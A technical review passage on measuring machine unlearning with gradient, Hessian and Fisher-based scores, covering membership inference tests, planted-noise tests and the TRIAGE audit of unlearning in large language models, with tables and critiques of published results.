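| Images | Members recognised | Non-members recognised | Balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy, attack on outputs only |
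|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 55.3 | 77.7 | 78.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.9 | 90.0 | 94.9 | 92.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 100 | 92.8 | 96.4 | 97.8 |

The test had a clearer advantage over the attack on outputs when the training set was smaller and the network overfitted more. With 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, the test's balanced accuracy was 90.9%, compared with 83.3% for the attack.

The 100% for members in the CIFAR-10 row is less impressive than it looks, because the test also classified 44.7% of all non-members as members. The network mislabelled 23.1% of the non-members, and the label rule rejects those without using self-influence. Self-influence rejected only about 42% of the non-members that the network labelled correctly.

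The test classifies 44.7% of new images as members. After a random deletion and retraining, it should also classify about 45% of the forgotten images as members, because they are then just like new ones. If an unlearned model retained a trace of the forgotten images, the test would classify them as members more often than new images. The tester can measure the rate for new images on the unlearned model itself. Cohen and Giryes did not apply their test to unlearned models.

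Data augmentation weakens the test. Most image classifiers train on randomly cropped and mirrored versions of each picture, so the network may never have trained on the exact picture being tested. With augmentation, the members' scores spread over a wider range, and in most cases the plain test no longer beat the best other attack. Cohen and Giryes then averaged both the gradient and its product with the inverse Hessian over many random transformations of the picture. The adapted test reached 66.2% on CIFAR-10, 89.8% on CIFAR-100 and 96.4% on Tiny ImageNet, and took about 16 seconds per image instead of 0.66.

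It is unclear how much the inverse Hessian contributed to these results. Cohen and Giryes ran the stochastic solver for one iteration. If that means a single step of the LiSSA recursion, a gradient $v$ becomes $2v-(\nabla^2\ell)v$, and the score is closer to a squared gradient norm with a correction than to self-influence. *ImpMIA* (2025) ran the same attack with four steps and averaged four estimates. It also uses plain gradient norms as a baseline, because training drives the gradients of training points toward zero. However, it notes that these norms fail under strong augmentation.

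### Is the loss enough?

The loss takes one forward pass to compute, so a gradient test has to offer something extra. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, proved that under one model of training it offers nothing. They assume that training is random and ends at parameters $\theta$ with probability

$$p(\theta)\propto \exp\Big(-\frac1T\sum_i \ell_i(\theta)\Big)$$

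The sum runs over the training points, and the temperature $T$ sets how much the result varies between runs. Now take a tester who knows every training point except possibly $z$. Let $p_0$ be the distribution of models trained without $z$ and $p_1$ the distribution of models trained with it. Adding $z$ multiplies the probability of each model by $e^{-\ell_z(\theta)/T}$, and the result then has to be rescaled so that it adds up to 1:

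$$\frac{p_1(\theta)}{p_0(\theta)}=\frac{e^{-\ell_z(\theta)/T}}{\int e^{-\ell_z(t)/T}\,p_0(t)\,dt}$$

The integral does not involve the model under test. Writing it as $e^{-\tau/T}$ gives

$$\ln\frac{p_1(\theta)}{p_0(\theta)}=\frac{\tau-\ell_z(\theta)}{T}$$

No test can do better than one based on this ratio, which depends on the model only through its loss on $z$. The threshold $\tau$ is a kind of average loss on $z$ among models that did not train on $z$, so $\tau$ is low for easy points and high for hard ones. For example, if $T=1$, $\tau=2$ and the measured loss is 0.5, the ratio is $e^{1.5}\approx4.5$, which raises a 50% probability of membership to about 82%. Estimating $\tau$ is the hard part because it depends on models trained without $z$.

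Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, object to the assumed distribution because it fits a special kind of training that adds carefully scaled noise and shrinks its steps toward zero. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent takes a finite number of fixed-size steps, and its randomness comes from the choice of batches.

Their own description of training has assumptions as well:

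- The loss is approximately quadratic around the minimum that training approaches.
- Training has run long enough for the parameters to fluctuate around that minimum in a stable way.
- The average loss at the minimum is not zero, and each point's loss is close to the average.
- Adding or removing $z$ changes neither the Hessian nor the loss at the minimum.

The two theories disagree because they predict different fluctuations in the parameters. Under the distribution of Sablayrolles and colleagues, the parameters vary a lot along flat directions of the loss and little along steep ones. With stochastic gradient descent, batch noise is stronger along steep directions. This roughly cancels the stronger pull back toward the minimum, so the parameters vary about equally in every direction.

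If the fluctuations are equal in all directions, the natural test is to measure which minimum the model is closer to. Call the minimum with $z$ in the training data $\theta_1$ and the one without it $\theta_0$. Let $L_0$ be the summed loss of the other points divided by $n$. For a quadratic loss, the inverse Hessian converts a gradient into a distance from the minimum:

$$\theta-\theta_0= H^{-1}\nabla L_0(\theta)=u_0,\qquad \theta-\theta_1= u_0+\frac1n u_z,\qquad u_z=H^{-1}\nabla\ell_z(\theta)$$

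Subtracting the squared distances gives

$$\|\theta-\theta_1\|^2-\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2=\frac2n\,u_0^\top u_z+\frac1{n^2}\|u_z\|^2$$

A negative value means the model is closer to where training with $z$ would have taken it. These are the main inverse-Hessian terms in Suri and colleagues' score, which also contains the loss and small corrections for weight decay. The loss cannot replace them because it reflects only the movement that affects the model's prediction for $z$. Under the other theory, the tester would have to weight the distances by the curvature, and the weighted difference reduces to the loss.

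Up to scale, $\nabla L_0$ is the remaining gradient on the retained data that Guo and colleagues measure after certified removal. If an unlearned model is exactly at the minimum for the retain set, then $u_0=0$ and only the positive term is left, which counts against membership. A remaining trace of $z$ appears as a leftover gradient that points against $u_z$.

The assumptions exclude some of the most interesting cases. Suri and colleagues expect the Hessian to stay the same when $z$ is removed if the dataset is large enough and $z$ is not an outlier. Removing an isolated point like A in the earlier regression would change the Hessian a great deal, because A supplies nearly all the curvature in its direction. The assumptions also require a non-zero loss, which rules out a perfect fit.

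### What the inverse-Hessian test found

Suri and colleagues tried the score on three small problems. The table gives the AUC, followed by the percentage of members detected at a 1% false-positive rate. The reference-models column gives results for a strong attack that compares the loss with the losses of 127 other models.

| Data | Loss | Self-influence | Reference models | Inverse-Hessian test |
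|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 0.531 (1.0) | 0.531 (1.0) | 0.644 (4.7) | 0.703 (13.7) |
| Handwritten digits, odd or even | 0.500 (1.0) | 0.500 (1.0) | 0.568 (2.8) | 0.542 (2.6) |
| Clothing images | 0.507 (1.0) | 0.507 (1.0) | 0.578 (3.0) | 0.594 (4.1) |

The inverse-Hessian test did much better than the reference-model attack on shopping records and about as well on the images. But it had the advantage of assuming that the tester knows every other training record, and it did much worse without that knowledge. To see how much this advantage mattered, Suri and colleagues ran a loss-based attack with the same knowledge on a smaller version of the shopping data, training 100 reference models for each record under test. That attack reached an AUC of 0.737, compared with 0.791 for the inverse-Hessian test.

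An outside attacker would rarely know all the other records, but a company checking its own deletions does because it still has the retain set. The requirement is therefore much less of an obstacle for unlearning than for an attack.

The size of the estimated influence was nearly useless by itself. On the smaller shopping data, a score based only on $\|u_z\|^2$ detected 1.0% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, the same as guessing. The product $u_0^\top u_z$ detected 2.6%, and the two together detected 17.6%. The main sign that a point is a member is that its estimated influence lines up with the displacement of the model, which a gradient norm does not measure.

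Self-influence was no better than the plain loss in these experiments, but Cohen and Giryes had found it highly effective. Overfitting probably explains much of the difference. Cohen and Giryes trained ResNet-18 networks on 25,000 images, and these labelled practically every training image correctly but only 76% of test images on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. The shopping network labelled 90% of test records correctly. Suri and colleagues also used the raw score without the rule about correct labels, though they computed the Hessian exactly.

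The models were tiny. The shopping network had 32 hidden units and roughly 23,000 parameters, the clothing network had about 4,800 parameters, and the digit model was a logistic regression. For the shopping network, preparing the exact Hessian took 43 minutes, and each record then took 0.16 seconds. Conjugate gradients avoided storing the Hessian and gave the same AUC to within 0.001, but took 85 seconds per record. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so its full Hessian would have more than 100 trillion entries.

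The test also often detected different members than the reference-model method did. At a false-positive rate of 30%, the two methods detected 64.0% and 65.2% of members, but they classified only 43.6% of members the same way. If their classifications had been independent, they would have agreed on about 54%. An evaluator who uses only one method could miss many points that the other would detect.

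Both theorems can be correct because each assumes a different description of training. Suri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how far the best test with access to parameters would outperform the best test without it. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) still cites the 2019 result as a reason to study only attacks on outputs. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) instead derives a likelihood-ratio test from the gradients at successive checkpoints, and finds that points are easier to detect when their gradients differ from the average gradient.

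These derivations compare models from ordinary training with and without a point, so they don't cover a model unlearned by gradient ascent or by adding noise to its parameters. A tester could still compute the scores, but would need retrained models or fresh points to learn which values are normal.

### Planting noise with a known distribution

Pawelczyk and colleagues avoid this problem by adding a signal to the training data whose behaviour is known exactly when no trace remains. They add independent normal noise with standard deviation $\epsilon$ to every pixel of some randomly chosen training images. They record the noise $\xi$ for each image, leave the labels unchanged and train as usual. The noise barely affects accuracy. The noisy images then become the forget set.

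After unlearning, they go back to the clean version $x$ of each image and compute the input gradient $g=\nabla_x\ell(\theta;x,y)$. This is the derivative of the loss with respect to the pixels, not the parameters. The score for the image is

$$I=\frac{g^\top\xi}{\epsilon\,\|g\|}$$

Suppose the model has no dependence on the noise, as after retraining without these images. Then $g$ is independent of $\xi$ and can be treated as fixed. Let $a=g/\|g\|$, a vector of length 1, so that

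$$I=\sum_k a_k\,\frac{\xi_k}{\epsilon}$$

Each $\xi_k/\epsilon$ is an independent standard normal variable, so their sum with weights $a_k$ is normal with mean 0 and variance $\sum_k a_k^2=1$. The score's reference distribution is therefore standard normal for any image, easy or hard, and for any network or gradient size. This means the test needs no reference models or retraining.

A model that trained on the noisy version should have a low loss at $x+\xi$. Moving from $x$ toward $x+\xi$ therefore tends to lower the loss, which tilts the gradient away from the noise and makes the score negative. The published histograms show negative scores, with an average of $-0.346$ for a network trained on CIFAR-10, although the accompanying text describes the shift as positive. The average was 0.013 for freshly drawn noise not used in training.

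The tilt is very slight. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a gradient exactly aligned with the noise would give a score of about $\sqrt{3072}\approx55$. A shift of 0.346 in a single image's score would be weak evidence, but the experiment had 750 images. If there were no trace, the average of 750 scores would have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{750}\approx0.037$, so the observed average of $-0.346$ is more than nine standard deviations from zero. After unlearning by further training with added noise, the average was $-0.234$, still more than six standard deviations from zero.

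### Detection rates after unlearning

Pawelczyk and colleagues mostly report the share of noisy images that the score detects at a false-positive rate of 1%. They tested eight unlearning methods on ResNet-18, giving each up to 10% of the computation used for training. The table shows results for six of them with a forget set of 750 images. For a retrained model, the expected detection rate is 1%, and the measured test accuracy was 89.9%.

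| Method | Images detected (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 2.8 | – |
| Further training on the retain set | 2.8 | 90.2 |
| The same, last three layers only | 2.7 | 90.2 |
| Last three layers reset and retrained | 2.6 | 88.8 |
| Ascent on the forget set with training on the retain set | 2.4 | 85.0 |
| Ascent on the forget set alone | 1.8 | 62.1 |
| Further training with added noise | 1.5 | 87.3 |

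The score detected about 21 of the 750 images before unlearning and 11 after the most successful method, compared with the 7 or 8 expected by chance. It detected so few because the shift is small. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations from zero, and a normal distribution shifted by 0.346 has only 2.4% of its values beyond it. The average score is much better at showing that a forget set left a trace than the detection rate, which describes how exposed a single image is.

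The remaining methods were SCRUB and selective synaptic dampening. SCRUB trains a copy of the model to imitate the original on the retain set and differ from it on the forget set. Selective synaptic dampening shrinks parameters whose Fisher information is much larger on the forget set than on the rest of the data. Neither method removed the noise completely, and none of the dampening settings that Pawelczyk and colleagues tried did so.

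Most of these methods would have passed a membership test based on the loss. But at the same false-positive rate, that test detected hardly any of the images to be forgotten even in the original network, which had trained on them. Any test of unlearning needs to be checked on the original model, because if it can't detect the deleted points there, failing to detect them after unlearning is no evidence that their trace is gone.

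The evidence for language models is weaker. Pawelczyk and colleagues fine-tuned a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 to classify film reviews and added the noise to the word embeddings. With noise in 1.5% of the reviews and a false-positive rate of 10%, the score detected only 11.9% of the noised reviews before unlearning. Detection rates after four unlearning methods ranged from 11.7% to 12.1%, so the experiment could hardly have distinguished successful unlearning from failure. With noise in 2.5% of the reviews, the detection rate before unlearning was 14.3%. Noisy training lowered this to 11.0%, but accuracy was then 81.4%, compared with 88.5% after retraining.

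### Why the noise survived

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures. The first is that poisoned data may move a model much further than the same number of ordinary points, so that undoing the movement takes more steps than the budget allows. They checked this with logistic regression on fixed image features, where retraining without 384 poisoned points changed the parameters much more than retraining without 384 random clean ones.

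The other explanation is that the poisoned points may move the parameters in directions that the clean data do not involve, so further training on clean data cannot move them back. In a linear regression with 1,000 inputs, of which only 50 carried useful information, the steps computed from clean data were almost perpendicular to the change that would have removed the poison. The earlier two-parameter example is the extreme case, since the retained point had no effect on the second parameter.

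Both checks used other kinds of poison, designed to lower accuracy or cause particular mistakes. Neither used Gaussian noise, so they are only indirect evidence about the detection rates above. Those rates fit the second explanation fairly well. Further training on clean images left the detection rate at 2.8%, while adding random noise, which moves the parameters in all directions, lowered it to 1.5%.

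The first explanation also has some support. With noisy training, the rate fell from 2.0% after six passes over the data to 1.7% after eight and 1.5% after ten. Resetting the last three layers gave no such improvement with more passes, possibly because it leaves the earlier layers unchanged, and those layers also trained on the noise.

### What planted noise cannot check

Independence guarantees that the score follows the standard normal distribution, but a score that matches this distribution does not prove that a model has forgotten. A network that has lost all useful structure would also pass, so gradient ascent's rate of 1.8% has to be read together with its accuracy of 62.1%. A model might also retain information about the noisy images that does not affect the input gradient at their clean versions. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026), which cites Pawelczyk and colleagues, argues that scores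 computed from a model's outputs cannot prove forgetting either.

Unlearning methods that use the forget set are also hard to test because they train on the noise a second time. Gradient ascent raises the loss at $x+\xi$, which pushes the score up from its negative value and could eventually make it positive. If unlearning stopped as the score crossed zero, the average score would suggest that no trace remained, although the model's parameters would still depend on the noise.

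Users of the score also have to choose the noise strength. Sepahvand and colleagues set the variance to 0.062 instead of the 0.32 that Pawelczyk and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18. They judged unlearning by how much the score changed. The score's remaining distance from zero is more informative because it is the part of the shift that the method failed to remove. In the example above, about two thirds of the average shift remained after noisy training.

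The greatest limitation is that the noise has to be in the data before training begins. If someone asks for the deletion of a photograph that had no noise added, there is no $\xi$ on record, so the test cannot be run. A company could add noise to a random sample of its training images and use them to compare unlearning methods, which takes about half a minute of computation for ResNet-18. But the results would apply to ordinary deletions only if a method removes planted noise about as easily as it removes the content of a photograph, and the second explanation for the failures gives a reason to doubt that.

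## What do Fisher-based measures show about unlearning in large language models?

An outside auditor of a large language model usually has no planted noise in the training data to test for and no retrained model to compare against. In *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) explain that the training data are too large to retrain on and that companies often keep them private. They therefore define the goal without reference to a retrained model, saying that the unlearned model should no longer memorise the unwanted content and should preserve everything else. This goal does not determine what gradient norm or Fisher trace a model should have after forgetting. Recent Fisher-based audits of language models instead measure how far unlearning moved the model from its original state.

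Even when retraining is possible, the outcome of unlearning depends on the model's training history. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, varied when in training a language model learned the forget set. The model consistently forgot the set more slowly when it had learned it immediately before unlearning.

### Untraining and unlearning

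Developers often want to remove a body of knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, not just a list of texts. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term “Machine Unlearning” Is Overused in LLMs*, object that the term now covers deleting personal data, refusing harmful requests, suppressing copyrighted text and updating facts. It originally meant removing the influence of data, which has a concrete baseline in a model retrained without that data.

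Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, propose separate names for two goals. Let $F$ be the forget set, and let $F_{\text{full}}$ contain every training example of the concept or behaviour that $F$ represents. With $\mathcal A$ for the training recipe and $D$ for the training data, the target models are

$$\text{untraining: }\mathcal A(D\setminus F),\qquad \text{unlearning: }\mathcal A(D\setminus F_{\text{full}})$$

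Untraining removes only the effect of the examples in the forget set. Suppose the training data contain many circles and few stars, and the forget set consists of two circles and one star. After perfect untraining, the model still recognises the two circles because it trained on the other circles, but it gets the star wrong. After unlearning the concept "circle or star", it should get all circles and stars wrong.

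The two goals coincide if the forget set contains every example of the concept. Otherwise they can conflict, as with the woman's address that appeared on two nearly identical web pages. Untraining one page should leave the address in the model, while unlearning the address requires removing the effect of both pages. For a broad concept, it may be impossible to list all of $F_{\text{full}}$, and a few examples do not determine the concept's boundaries. The reference model is then poorly defined, and it also takes a lot of compute to train.

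### How TRIAGE measures a change

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, ask whether an unlearning method changes a model mainly around the target knowledge. Their first measure, Concept Fisher or CoFi, uses the diagonal of the empirical Fisher. Let $\hat F(C;\theta)$ be this diagonal for a collection of texts $C$, where the loss measures how badly the model predicts each next token. If $\theta$ denotes the original parameters and $\theta'$ the unlearned ones, the relative shift is

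$$\Delta\text{CoFi}(C)=100\%\times\frac{\|\hat F(C;\theta)-\hat F(C;\theta')\|}{\|\hat F(C;\theta)\|}$$

Becker and Liebig's efficacy score adds up the Fisher diagonal, whereas CoFi compares it entry by entry. If two Fisher values change from (3, 4) to (4, 3), their sum and the efficacy score stay the same, but the CoFi shift is 28%. However, CoFi does not show whether values rose or fell. Raising or lowering every value by 10% gives the same 10% shift, although the efficacy score would improve in one case and worsen in the other.

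The other measure, Concept Hessian or CHess, applies the same formula to the diagonal of the Hessian. Ataee and Triantafillou estimate this diagonal with random probes, without forming the full matrix. Each probe is a vector $z$ whose entries are independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Multiplying the Hessian by $z$, and then entry $i$ of the result by $z_i$, gives

$$z_i(Hz)_i=H_{ii}+\sum_{j\ne i}z_iz_jH_{ij}$$

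The products $z_iz_j$ average to zero, so only the diagonal entry remains on average. For the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), the probe (1, 1) gives (3, 4) and the probe (1, −1) gives (1, 2). Their average is (2, 3), the true diagonal. The product $Hz$ comes from the difference between two gradients:

$$Hz\approx\frac{\nabla\mathcal L(\theta+\epsilon z)-\nabla\mathcal L(\theta-\epsilon z)}{2\epsilon},\qquad \epsilon=0.001$$

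Ataee and Triantafillou usually use four probes per batch of text. They compute both measures over the main weight matrices in every layer, the same matrices that most of the tested unlearning methods adjust.

### Three kinds of text and four classes of update

TRIAGE computes the shifts on text to be forgotten, related text that the model should keep, and general text from Wikipedia. When the target is hazardous biology, the related text covers ordinary bioscience. Comparing only the text to be forgotten with general text would miss damage to this neighbouring knowledge. Results from *PreUnlearn* (2026) support including the related text. Across two model families and three algorithms, damage from unlearning extended beyond the target and decreased with distance in meaning.

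The Fisher shifts alone determine the class of an update, by rules applied in this order:

- A no-op shifts every kind of text by less than 1.5%.
- A globally destructive update shifts general text by more than 1% and by at least 0.75 times the larger of the other two shifts.
- A partially localized update shifts the forget text more than the related text.
- A collateral-dominant update shifts the related text at least as much as the forget text.

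Ataee and Triantafillou chose the threshold of 0.75 because no update in their main experiment had a ratio between 0.66 and 0.85. The adjacency gap is the shift on forget text minus the shift on related text, and it is positive for a partially localized update.

They tested 12 methods on Llama-3.2-3B, Zephyr-7B-β, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B. The benchmarks were WMDP, which covers hazardous biological and cybersecurity knowledge, TOFU, which contains invented biographies, and MUSE, which contains news and books. They tested Qwen only on WMDP and the MUSE books. For most benchmarks, they averaged the shifts over three random samples of 200 texts.

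### Results for hazardous knowledge

The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP. All numbers are percentages, and the last two columns give the relative loss of accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

| Method | Fisher shift, forget text | Fisher shift, related text | Fisher shift, general text | Hessian shift, forget text | Accuracy lost, forget | Accuracy lost, related |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
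| ATU | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 22.3 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Obliviate | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 22.7 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| RSV | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 22.3 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| RMU | 7.05 | 6.04 | 0.24 | 51.7 | 48.4 | 27.9 |
| Adaptive-RMU | 6.43 | 6.62 | 0.50 | 48.9 | 53.9 | 49.2 |
| NPO | 6.06 | 12.24 | 1.85 | 54.0 | 29.4 | 16.4 |
| SimNPO | 6.56 | 11.62 | 2.20 | 55.1 | 32.0 | 22.9 |
| DPO | 7.60 | 17.82 | 0.22 | 55.8 | 9.3 | 6.6 |
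| LoKU+FILA | 14.21 | 14.41 | 12.20 | 57.6 | 58.9 | 59.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 4.17 | 6.86 | 15.26 | 56.0 | 55.1 | 57.4 |
| Gradient difference | 2.81 | 4.69 | 11.40 | 54.2 | 55.1 | 59.0 |
| SPUL | 5.24 | 5.54 | 21.87 | 57.0 | 55.1 | 59.0 |

The first three methods are no-ops, and the last four are globally destructive. RMU, which disrupts the model's internal activations on forget text, is the only partially localized method. Adaptive-RMU is collateral-dominant, as are NPO, SimNPO and DPO, which adapt a technique for training models on preferred and rejected answers.

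RMU's classification is fragile. The 95% confidence intervals for its shifts overlap, at 7.05 ± 0.32 for forget text and 6.04 ± 1.19 for related text. On biology alone, the shift was slightly smaller for forget text (5.98%) than for related text (6.03%). In a separate robustness check on the biology text, the shift was again larger for forget text (5.66%) than for related text (4.81%).

The sizes of the shifts are also hard to interpret. NPO multiplied perplexity on the forget text by about $10^{31}$. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the average loss rose by about 71. Squared gradients should change by far more than 6% when the loss rises that much. Ataee and Triantafillou compute the Fisher values in log space, and the percentages make more sense if the norms compare logarithms. If a Fisher value has a logarithm of −20, a 7% change in the logarithm is 1.4,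 which changes the value itself by a factor of about four.

### Why do unchanged models have large Hessian shifts?

The three no-op methods have Hessian shifts of 22% to 29% across the three kinds of text, but their Fisher shifts are below 1%. Ataee and Triantafillou describe this as little change and elsewhere use ATU as an "untouched" baseline. ATU's values are unstable in a robustness check, which they attribute to using too few probes for a model whose true shift is near the measurement floor.

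Estimation noise probably explains most of the floor. In the two-parameter example, suppose an auditor uses the probe (1, 1) before unlearning and (1, −1) afterwards. The estimates are (3, 4) and (1, 2), a shift of 57% even if the model has not changed. Averaging over more text samples does not remove this bias, because the length of a difference is never negative. A narrow confidence interval can therefore surround a value that is mostly noise.

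The published numbers fit this explanation. On general text, the Hessian shift is 26.7% for both ATU and RMU and 27.3% for DPO, close to the values for other methods that left general text nearly unchanged. On Zephyr, where the floor is about 46% to 50%, the Hessian shift on forget text is 49.9% for RSV and 48.8% for ATU, although RSV's Fisher shift is 17.58%.

But the robustness check doesn't show the pattern expected from random probe noise alone. Going from two probes to eight should roughly halve that noise, yet ATU's shift on the biology forget text rose from 7.4% to 11.3%. With four probes the shift was 11.1%, compared with 20.7% in the main results for the same text and number of probes. Rounding errors in the difference between two nearly equal gradients, or the treatment of very small values in log space, may contribute.

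The paper's conclusion mentions analyses of null interventions and noise floors, but the appendices don't compare the original model with itself. Running the estimator twice on that model with different probes would measure the noise floor directly. Without that measurement, a Hessian shift can only be interpreted by comparing it with the shifts from no-op methods on the same model and text. By that standard, RMU's shift of 51.7% is well above the floor of about 22%.

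### Agreement with behavioural tests

The Fisher measure agrees well with accuracy when an update does almost nothing or ruins the model. Across the four models, 11 of the 12 no-op results on WMDP stayed within about one percentage point of the original accuracy on every kind of question. All 13 globally destructive updates substantially reduced general accuracy, 11 of them to the level of guessing.

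Accuracy and Fisher shifts gave different results for related knowledge. Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO and DPO reduced accuracy more on forget questions than on related ones, but their Fisher shifts were larger on related text. Across all 12 methods on Llama-3.1-8B, the difference in accuracy loss between forget and related material was almost uncorrelated with the corresponding difference in Fisher shift (correlation −0.13). Ataee and Triantafillou suggest that CoFi may detect internal changes that don't affect behaviour, or that the questions may miss hidden damage.

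Part of the disagreement arises because the accuracy comparison used a small sample of related questions. On the full set of 100 computer-security questions, the nearly unchanged ATU model answered 82 correctly, while SimNPO's model answered 48 (41% fewer) and DPO's answered 70 (15% fewer). On the hazardous cybersecurity questions, they answered 38% and 11% fewer correctly than ATU. In this subject, both methods therefore damaged related knowledge about as much as the target knowledge, which fits the Fisher results better. Accuracy on related biology questions, however, hardly changed.

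The models' behaviour on the related text had also changed, with NPO, SimNPO and DPO multiplying perplexity by $10^{28}$ to $10^{30}$, although the models could still choose many correct answers in an exam. The damage could therefore be detected from perplexity without gradients, but perplexity did not show more damage to the related text than to the forget text. The accuracy comparison used exam questions while the Fisher comparison used passages of text, so a mismatch between them need not reflect a difference between internal structure and behaviour.

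The results for Qwen are even harder to interpret. Ten methods left accuracy on hazardous biology questions between 82.8% and 83.1%, although some multiplied perplexity on the forget text by more than $10^{60}$. This discrepancy would need an explanation before the Qwen results could serve as evidence that Fisher shifts reveal effects that ordinary tests miss.

### Does a larger shift mean more durable forgetting?

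Ataee and Triantafillou fine-tuned the unlearned models on 50 forget documents to see how much accuracy returned. On Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy on hazardous questions rose by 27.4 percentage points for RMU and 30.2 for Adaptive-RMU. It barely rose for the no-op methods, which had removed no knowledge, or for the three globally destructive methods tested, whose models remained broken.

Among the eight models that were not globally destroyed, the Fisher shift on forget text had a correlation of 0.76 with the recovered accuracy. Ataee and Triantafillou conclude that the shift contains information about later recovery that accuracy does not. Their results give little support for this, because the recovery could be predicted almost exactly from how much accuracy each method had removed. RMU had lowered average accuracy by 27.6 points, from 57.0% to 29.4%, and the model recovered nearly all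 of that loss. With the other four active methods that left the model working, the models recovered between 95% and 111% of their losses.

The correlation comes mainly from the difference between no-op and active methods. Among the five active methods, DPO had the largest Fisher shift on forget text (7.60%) and the smallest recovery (5.9 points). Its recovery was small because it had removed little accuracy.

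This experiment is strong evidence that a large shift does not prove removal. Fine-tuning on 50 documents restored accuracy on more than 3,000 questions, which suggests that much of the knowledge had remained in the models. Ataee and Triantafillou also call a large shift evidence of structural change, which could come from removing knowledge, suppressing it or changing how the model expresses it. Low recovery does not prove removal either. For gradient ascent on Zephyr, the same fine-tuning raised accuracy on hazardous questions by 16.5 points and general accuracy from 26.3% to 54.5%, so it partly repaired a broken model.

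### The class depends on the model and the text

Each class describes a single unlearning run rather than a method in general. RMU is a no-op on Qwen, partially localized on both Llama models and collateral-dominant on Zephyr. NPO is collateral-dominant on WMDP for every model, but on the MUSE books its Fisher shift for Llama-3.1-8B is 13.29% on forget text and 0.03% on related text.

The result for books may be due more to the texts than to NPO. Ataee and Triantafillou compared the 10,000 parameters with the largest Fisher values for each set of texts in Llama-3.1-8B before unlearning. The related books shared 74.8% of these parameters with general text but only 53.5% with the forget books. Unlearning the forget books could therefore leave the related books nearly untouched even if NPO is not very selective. The Fisher estimate for the forget set also used only about 205,000 of its 973,000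 tokens, all from one book.

On TOFU and MUSE news, most methods barely changed the Fisher values. Ataee and Triantafillou point out that this could be a failure to forget or correct untraining, which may need only a small change. On TOFU, failure is more likely, because several methods, including RMU and NPO, left the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B practically unchanged on the biographies it was meant to forget. A model that had never trained on these biographies could learn their style from the others but could not know the invented facts, so it should predict the text less well.

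On the MUSE news articles, SPUL multiplied Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity on the forget text by 11, but the Fisher shift was only 0.03%. Ataee and Triantafillou attribute this to CoFi responding only when the ranking of correct answers changes. But CoFi's definition doesn't involve a ranking, and an elevenfold rise in perplexity would normally change the gradients, so the cause remains unclear.

TRIAGE also compares each unlearned model only with the original. Without a retrained model for comparison, an auditor can't tell whether a shift of 7% is too small, about right or too large. Retraining would be feasible for TOFU because its biographies enter the model through fine-tuning. An auditor could fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on only the retained biographies and measure its Fisher shift from the original.

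### Other audits of language models

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) also computes the diagonal of the empirical Fisher. It interprets a large shift toward lower values after unlearning as a flatter loss and less sensitive parameters. On the forget set, the same shift would raise Becker and Liebig's efficacy score, and they treat a higher score as a sign of worse forgetting. The empirical Fisher alone is not enough to determine which interpretation is right, because it also falls when a model fits the text better.

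Other audits don't use gradients. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) divides information about the forgotten data into the part that only the original model holds and the part that the unlearned model also holds, called residual knowledge. Residual knowledge correlated strongly with vulnerability to attacks. It is a closer measure of what remains after unlearning, though a retrained model could also share information with the original because it learned similar facts from other texts. *PreUnlearn* predicts the damage from unlearning in advance, using only features of the texts, such as their similarity and relative length.

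An auditor could also recompute influence functions on the unlearned model, using the Kronecker-factored approximation that Grosse and colleagues applied to large language models. But these estimates can be large even for texts the model never trained on, so the auditor would again need to know the usual estimates for comparable unseen texts.

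## How can a score improve while the point's influence remains?

A gradient score depends on how well the model fits a point, how sensitive its outputs are and which of many equivalent parameter settings it has. An unlearning method can change any of these without bringing the model closer to a retrained one. A score can also stay bad after a perfect deletion, because the model can learn the same thing from other training points.

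### Overshooting the retrained model

Raising the loss on a forgotten point usually enlarges its gradient, which can grow larger than it would be in a retrained model. In the earlier dataset of nine 0s and one 10, retraining without the 10 moves the parameter to 0 and gives the 10 an efficacy score of 0.01. Gradient ascent on the 10 could instead move the parameter to −10, which raises the squared gradient to 400 and lowers the score to 0.0025. Becker and Liebig treat lower scores as better, so this model would rank above the retrained one. But it predicts −10 for the nine 0s, and its average loss on them is 50 instead of 0. Its parameter also still depends on the 10, because gradient ascent used that point to compute the update.

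Large models overshoot too. When Ataee and Triantafillou applied gradient ascent to Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity on the hazardous texts rose by a factor of about $10^{72}$, so the average loss per token rose by about 166. Guessing evenly among Llama's roughly 128,000 tokens would give a loss of only about 12. The unlearned model gave the actual tokens far less probability than guessing would, and this gap is a trace of the unlearning.

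An evaluator should therefore treat the retrained model's score as a target that a method can miss by scoring too high or too low. If the deleted points were chosen at random, fresh points can supply this target. The evaluator still has to check accuracy on retained and test data, because a badly damaged model has large gradients on fresh points as well as deleted ones.

### Changing only the output layer

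Becker and Liebig describe a network whose early layers extract features and whose last layers classify them. Reinitialising the classifier would ruin accuracy and could defeat an attack, but the features would still contain information about the training data. They use the example to show that low accuracy and failed attacks do not prove forgetting. The example applies equally to their own score, because the gradient of the last layer is the prediction error times the features, and reinitialising the classifier makes the error larger.

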